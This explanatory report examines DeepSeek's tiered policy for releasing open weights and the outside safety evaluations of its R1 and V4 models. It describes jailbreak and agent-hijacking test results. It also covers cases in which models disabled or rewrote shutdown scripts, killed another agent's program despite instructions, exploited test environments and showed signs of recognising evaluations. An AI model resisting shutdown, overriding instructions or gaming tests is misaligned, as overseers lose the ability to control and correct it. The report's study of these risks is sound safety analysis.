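Reports disagree about which models must undergo unguarded evaluation. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the most detailed account of the twelve pages, lists it among the conditions for the middle tier, L2. Yicai, Beijing News and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to publish. The broader reading is more likely. The L2 list probably repeats a general requirement, and without an unguarded test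 DeepSeek would have little basis for judging any downloadable model.

Testing a model with its filters off is still not demanding enough, because an attacker would also retrain the model to stop it refusing. None of these reports describes evaluators doing this before they measure what a model can do.

After testing, DeepSeek estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. According to Zhidongxi, it also records the sources of uncertainty, the release's *marginal* contribution (the danger it adds beyond what people can already get) and its *cumulative* contribution. The cumulative contribution is important for open weights because a series of releases can add a lot of danger even if each adds very little.

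### The three tiers

DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models. A model's overall ranking doesn't affect its tier, since a model with average scores elsewhere may be the best in the world at hacking.

| Tier | The model's level in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
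|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; an unguarded evaluation; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin, documented internally, between the remaining risk and the red line; approval by the ethics committee |

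Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in two areas. The scores are invented, and the example is simpler than the real procedure, which according to ChinaTechNews relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | New model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 40 | 70 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 72 | 70 | L3 |

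The low score on chemical and biological risk does not offset the high score on cyberattacks. DeepSeek could publish the weights only if it found that the model was far enough below the red line for cyberattacks, because anyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including the harmful ones. It could still offer the model through its app and website, which need a separate approval, with filters to block requests for help with hacking. It could also try to remove the hacking ability and test the model again. Guancha notes that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models.

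Alternatively, DeepSeek could wait. Suppose that a year later a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 on cyberattacks, and the best closed model has reached 90. DeepSeek's model still scores 72 and is just as capable of breaking into a hospital's network, but it has dropped from L3 to L1, so DeepSeek could publish it after the usual evaluations.

A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a weaker model protects hardly anyone if criminals can already download a stronger one. But the argument works only if the rival was right to publish. If several companies follow the same rule, each release relaxes the limit for the others, and freely available models can get better at hacking without anyone deciding that this is safe. A weaker model also adds some danger if it is cheaper to run or easier to retrain than the stronger one.

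The red lines should guard against that, because they depend on what a model could do in the world, not on what rivals have released. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If the strongest open-weight model has already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek could cross it too and still count as L1. DeepSeek might notice the problem through its record of cumulative risk, but the tier rules would not require it to act. Requiring a red-line analysis for L1 models would close this gap.

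### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee makes the decision on any L2 or L3 model. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee also supervises the policy, considers major revisions to it, and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need, but nothing in these accounts indicates that they can vote.

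DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. That should make it harder for product managers to pressure testers before a launch. The committee above them is less independent, because its members from management and the product team have a stake in the releases they vote on. Yicai doubts that companies will follow voluntary rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek has given no outsider the power to enforce its rules.

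If the committee or the evaluators find the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. According to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), it may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities. These steps concern release, and the accounts mention no rule for halting training. By contrast, Yicai reports that OpenAI had recently paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Yicai presents all three companies as part of the same move towards stronger safety governance. Control over release may be enough to deal with cyberattacks by customers, but it comes late for loss of control, because a model that resists its developers could cause trouble inside the company before release. DeepSeek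 does assess models during training, and it promises to protect their weights from theft.

Outsiders will mainly see the *model card*, which DeepSeek promises to publish with every general-purpose model. Each card must include technical details, known limitations, a description of the training data and a statement that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy. It must also name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any external tests, and give the reasons for the release. This improves on the 2024 pledge because people can check whether a card contains these things.

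The card will be least informative for the most dangerous models. An L3 model's release depends on its safety margin, but DeepSeek documents that margin internally and has not committed to publishing the full analysis. DeepSeek may have good reason to keep parts of it secret, since details of how close a model comes to helping with a weapon could help an attacker. It could still show the analysis to a trusted outside reviewer, but no such requirement appears in the accounts of the policy.

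### DeepSeek's case for open weights

Some developers took the policy as a sign that DeepSeek would stop publishing its models. DeepSeek had tried to prevent this reading at the start of the document, where it restates its commitment to open weights and says that openness is not itself the risk. DeepSeek wants to decide for each model which release channel to use and on what terms.

Guancha and Zhidongxi report that DeepSeek's first argument for openness is that it leads to faster research and economic innovation. DeepSeek also argues that outsiders can inspect an open model and check the developer's claims about it. Organisations can run the model on their own machines and keep their data there. They can also build defences suited to their needs, without depending on a single provider whose failure would affect everyone. ChinaTechNews adds that cybersecurity teams can run open models locally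 and that the open-source community can build safety tools with them.

The point about inspection is strong, and DeepSeek's own *Nature* paper supports it. Anyone with the weights could measure how weak R1 was without its filter, whereas outsiders can test a closed model only through whatever filters its owner leaves on. The point about defence depends more on the area. A bank can use a capable model to find and repair holes in its software before an attacker finds them. A city can't protect its residents against a new pathogen nearly as quickly, so an open model that is good at biology has a smaller defensive benefit. Separate tiers for each area let DeepSeek account for that difference, although the L2 and L3 rules are the same in all four areas.

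A staged release would help with the bank's problem. DeepSeek could offer a model online first, watch how people use it, and give defenders time to repair their systems before it publishes the weights. It has promised only to consider this for L2 models. After publication, it will follow public reports and research about the model and accept feedback, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

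DeepSeek says its licences and acceptable-use terms will cover the four kinds of harm. It now publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, change and resell them for almost any purpose. To prohibit cyberattacks or weapons work, DeepSeek would need a different licence or separate terms. Either would give it grounds to act against a company that openly broke the rules, but would do little to stop a criminal running a private copy.

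## What outside testers and critics found

Outsiders began testing R1 within days of its release in January 2025, eight months before DeepSeek published its own results in *Nature*. Some of these early tests were small, and at least one tester gave almost no details, but most of the results fit what DeepSeek later reported.

### Tests of R1 in 2025

On 31 January 2025, the network equipment company Cisco published *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. Cisco's researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, attacked R1 with 50 prompts chosen at random from HarmBench, and all 50 attacks succeeded. The sample was small, but if fewer than 94% of such attacks worked on R1, the chance of all 50 succeeding would have been less than one in twenty.

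Cisco sells software that protects companies' AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about unsafe models. But its published comparisons make R1 look less unusual. The same kind of attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, 86% against GPT-4o, 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers only 30.4% of the time, so Cisco's attacks were probably stronger. R1 ranked last in both tests, which is more informative than either test's percentages.

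A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested for bioweapons risk. Anthropic had checked whether models would produce information about such weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He said he did not think DeepSeek's models were "literally dangerous" yet, but that they might be soon.

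Amodei runs a competitor, and he had just published an essay calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had used or how other models had scored. DeepSeek's paper can't confirm or refute his claim, because its team never measured how much R1 could help someone make a biological weapon. In DeepSeek's test, R1 handled most direct harmful questions safely even without the filter, so "no blocks whatsoever" would be wrong as a description of R1 in general. It could still be right about specialised biology questions, which a model may not recognise as dangerous.

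In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Arrieta and other Spanish academics compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini on 1,260 automatically generated unsafe prompts. They judged 12% of R1's answers unsafe, against 1.2% of o3-mini's. The researchers had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme, and OpenAI's service blocked many of the prompts before the model could answer, so OpenAI's filter accounts for part of the tenfold gap. R1's 12% is between DeepSeek's own figures for direct questions, 8.5% with its filter and 25.2% without it, though DeepSeek used different questions and marking.

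The US government ran the largest of the 2025 tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its evaluation on 30 September. According to dig.watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four leading American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek's models weaker on nearly all of them and more expensive to use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists security and censorship among the shortcomings.

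Using a common jailbreak, CAISI got R1-0528, an update from May 2025, to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for somebody else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. An outsider could therefore turn a company's own agent against it, even if the company's staff have no bad intentions.

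CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes the US Commerce Secretary's warning that reliance on DeepSeek's models is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the two sides have little to dispute on jailbreaks, at least, because CAISI's figure of 94% is close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek had published two weeks earlier for R1 without its filter.

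### Tests of V4 and V4.1 in 2026

CAISI tested V4 Pro in the spring on nine benchmarks in five fields, this time measuring capability and cost, not safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May, puts the model about eight months behind the best American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests, because V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that are not public.

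The hacking result is the most relevant one for safety. On a set of 285 difficult cybersecurity puzzles, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's success rate at 32%, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Because that finding favors DeepSeek, it is harder to dismiss CAISI's work as advocacy for American companies.

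*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a May report for the American research group FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. However, 98–100% of the testers' jailbreak attempts succeeded.

In October, Reuters reported tests by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun tested a different model, V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. In the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, according to the Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). It used DeepSeek's public interface between 4 and 25 October. The runs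 before 17 October were probably of older versions, which Fangcun used for comparison. Fangcun said DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access.

V4.1 Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

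The drop from 39% to 2% is the most useful result here, because one added sentence should have little effect on a model that puts staying running above everything else. Fangcun's researchers gave a more ordinary explanation, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". Anyone who runs an agent can easily add an explicit instruction as a precaution, but it did not work in every case. In the episode with the other agent's program, V4.1 sometimes ignored a clear instruction.

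### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813

Unlike Fangcun, which worked without DeepSeek's help, Concordia AI did its testing at DeepSeek's request. Concordia is a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety and also sells advice on it. Its assessment of V4 Pro 0813, the August version, came out on 25 November 2026. Under the terms of the commission, Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings.

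Those terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a report, but a consultancy still generally wants to be hired again. Concordia also has ties to Z.AI, the maker of GLM 5.3 and one of the companies in the comparison. Staff of Concordia and Z.AI jointly wrote the guidance in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), and three of the Concordia contributors also wrote the DeepSeek assessment. DeepSeek had based its red lines on an earlier framework that Concordia co-wrote, so it paid for a test by people whose approach it already liked. The assessment's unflattering results are the best sign that none of this influenced it much.

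The 84-page assessment covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 measured how it tends to behave and seven measured how well it withstands attack. Concordia compared V4 Pro 0813 with the April version, GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It ran tests with and without safeguards added around the model, which it calls guardrails.

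| Area | What Concordia found | Limits of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model helps users find and exploit security holes, which lowers the skill an attacker needs | It could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | It beat human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences | The results do not establish that it could help at every stage of making a weapon |
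| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry | It was behind the strongest tested models on hard reasoning and on knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | It avoids persuading people on harmful topics much more than the April version did, but clearly less than the other models | Its covert manipulation was easier to spot than the April version's |
| Loss of control | It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and 12% with them | It showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

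In all five areas, Concordia rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best closed and open-weight models. This fits CAISI's earlier estimate of an eight-month lag. The rating would also place the model in the lowest tier, L1, of the release policy that DeepSeek published a week later, and the model would need no red-line analysis.

Yet the safeguards were weak. Under *adaptive* jailbreaks, which the attacker adjusts in response to the model's refusals, V4 Pro 0813's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain on biological risks. If both ranges use the same scale, the guardrails recovered less than half the loss in the area where they helped least, and could have recovered all of it only where they added 40 points or more.

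That is much less reassuring about filters than the 4.3% in the *Nature* paper, which came from ready-made jailbreaks. The guardrails may also have differed.

Concordia AI concluded that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". A weaker model that complies can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. With guardrails on, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models Concordia tested.

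Even the tests without guardrails probably understate the risk from a downloaded copy. Concordia used *black-box* testing (sending the model text and reading its replies), so it did not measure how easily someone could retrain the model to stop refusing.

### The altered shutdown scripts

The 40% figure produced most of the headlines. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Concordia put the model in a simulated work environment containing a script that would switch it off when a task was done. In one run, the model rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

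The percentage refers to relevant cases in a test that Concordia built to provoke this behaviour, so it does not show how often V4 Pro resists being turned off in ordinary use. According to Faisal, Concordia's researchers also warned against treating the behaviour as evidence of intent. Concordia's public summary does not give the model's permissions or the number of cases. Chance alone could move a 40% result by about 14 percentage points either way with 50 cases, and by about four with 500.

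Another difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. If the 40% and the 80% describe the same set of runs, these signs appeared in at least half of the runs in which the model altered the script. The 40% could be too low if the model behaved better than usual because it expected scrutiny, or too high if it treated the script as a puzzle it was meant to solve. Concordia took the result as an early warning and advised caution in interpreting the scores.

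Two Chinese groups, one paid by DeepSeek and the other not, found that recent DeepSeek models sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism while working on a task. The agreement between Fangcun's 39% and the other group's figure is largely luck, because the groups tested different models in different set-ups. Both groups also saw frequent signs that their models recognised the tests.

Concordia also noticed that V4 Pro 0813 tended to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. It identified few cases in which the model found a shortcut, so the behavior probably did not distort the capability scores much. The tendency still resembles the shutdown result, since in both the model worked around an obstacle to finish its task.

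### Grades for disclosure and preparation

A broader criticism is that DeepSeek tells the public less about its models' dangers, and prepares less for them, than its peers do. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has outside experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. DeepSeek got an F in July 2025 and a D in December 2025. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and Z.AI also got a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

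DeepSeek was well behind the three leaders on preparation and level with everyone else. The institute has acknowledged that its method may be poorly suited to Chinese companies, which have less reason to write voluntary rules because China already regulates AI by law. That is a better explanation for a missing policy document than for R1's jailbreak results.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose, on subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and use. DeepSeek scored 32 in the December 2025 edition, below the average of about 41 and far below IBM's leading score of 95. But OpenAI scored 35 and Meta 31, so the index is weak evidence that DeepSeek is unusually secretive. The index also covers much more than safety, and a company can score points for describing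 its hardware without having tested for anything dangerous.

These grades all predate the Concordia assessment and the systemic risk policy. The AI Safety Index grades companies on risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two subjects DeepSeek had published least about when the experts graded it. A new edition would have to consider the autumn's documents, although DeepSeek might get less credit for them if its policy file is still missing from its website.

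### Replies to the critics

DeepSeek has rarely answered its critics. It did not respond when the *South China Morning Post* asked about the Concordia assessment (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*), and it did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun's. The replies below are therefore points that can be made on DeepSeek's behalf.

Other companies' models fail the same kinds of test. Cisco's attacks nearly always worked on Llama and usually worked on GPT-4o. Shutdown resistance isn't unique to DeepSeek either. Palisade Research, an American group, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs even after an instruction to allow the shutdown, and far more often without that instruction. These results show that DeepSeek isn't the only company with the problem, but they don't account for CAISI's comparison of 94% with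 8%, which suggests that by late 2025 the leading American companies had found defences against common jailbreaks that DeepSeek lacked.

Another common objection is that the testers and critics have interests of their own. Cisco sells protection, Amodei runs a competitor and CAISI serves a rival government. Fangcun had a commercial connection to Tencent, another Chinese developer, which worked with Fangcun and a firm called Alice to test its own Hy4 model in November. But Concordia was working for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek tested its own model for the *Nature* paper. Both found that jailbreaks greatly weakened the model's safeguards, and a bias against China can't explain those findings. The objection is strongest against Amodei's remark, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

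The strongest reply is that DeepSeek has since paid for an outside test and accepted terms that gave it no control over the findings. 范 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that most companies that had commissioned such audits until then were American. In the results, Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April version, which FAR.AI had tested.

The assessment could offer only limited protection because it appeared 104 days after DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813. By then, people had long been able to download the weights, and DeepSeek had moved on to V4.1. Tencent had Hy4 tested before release, when a bad result could still have led it to change the model or delay the launch.
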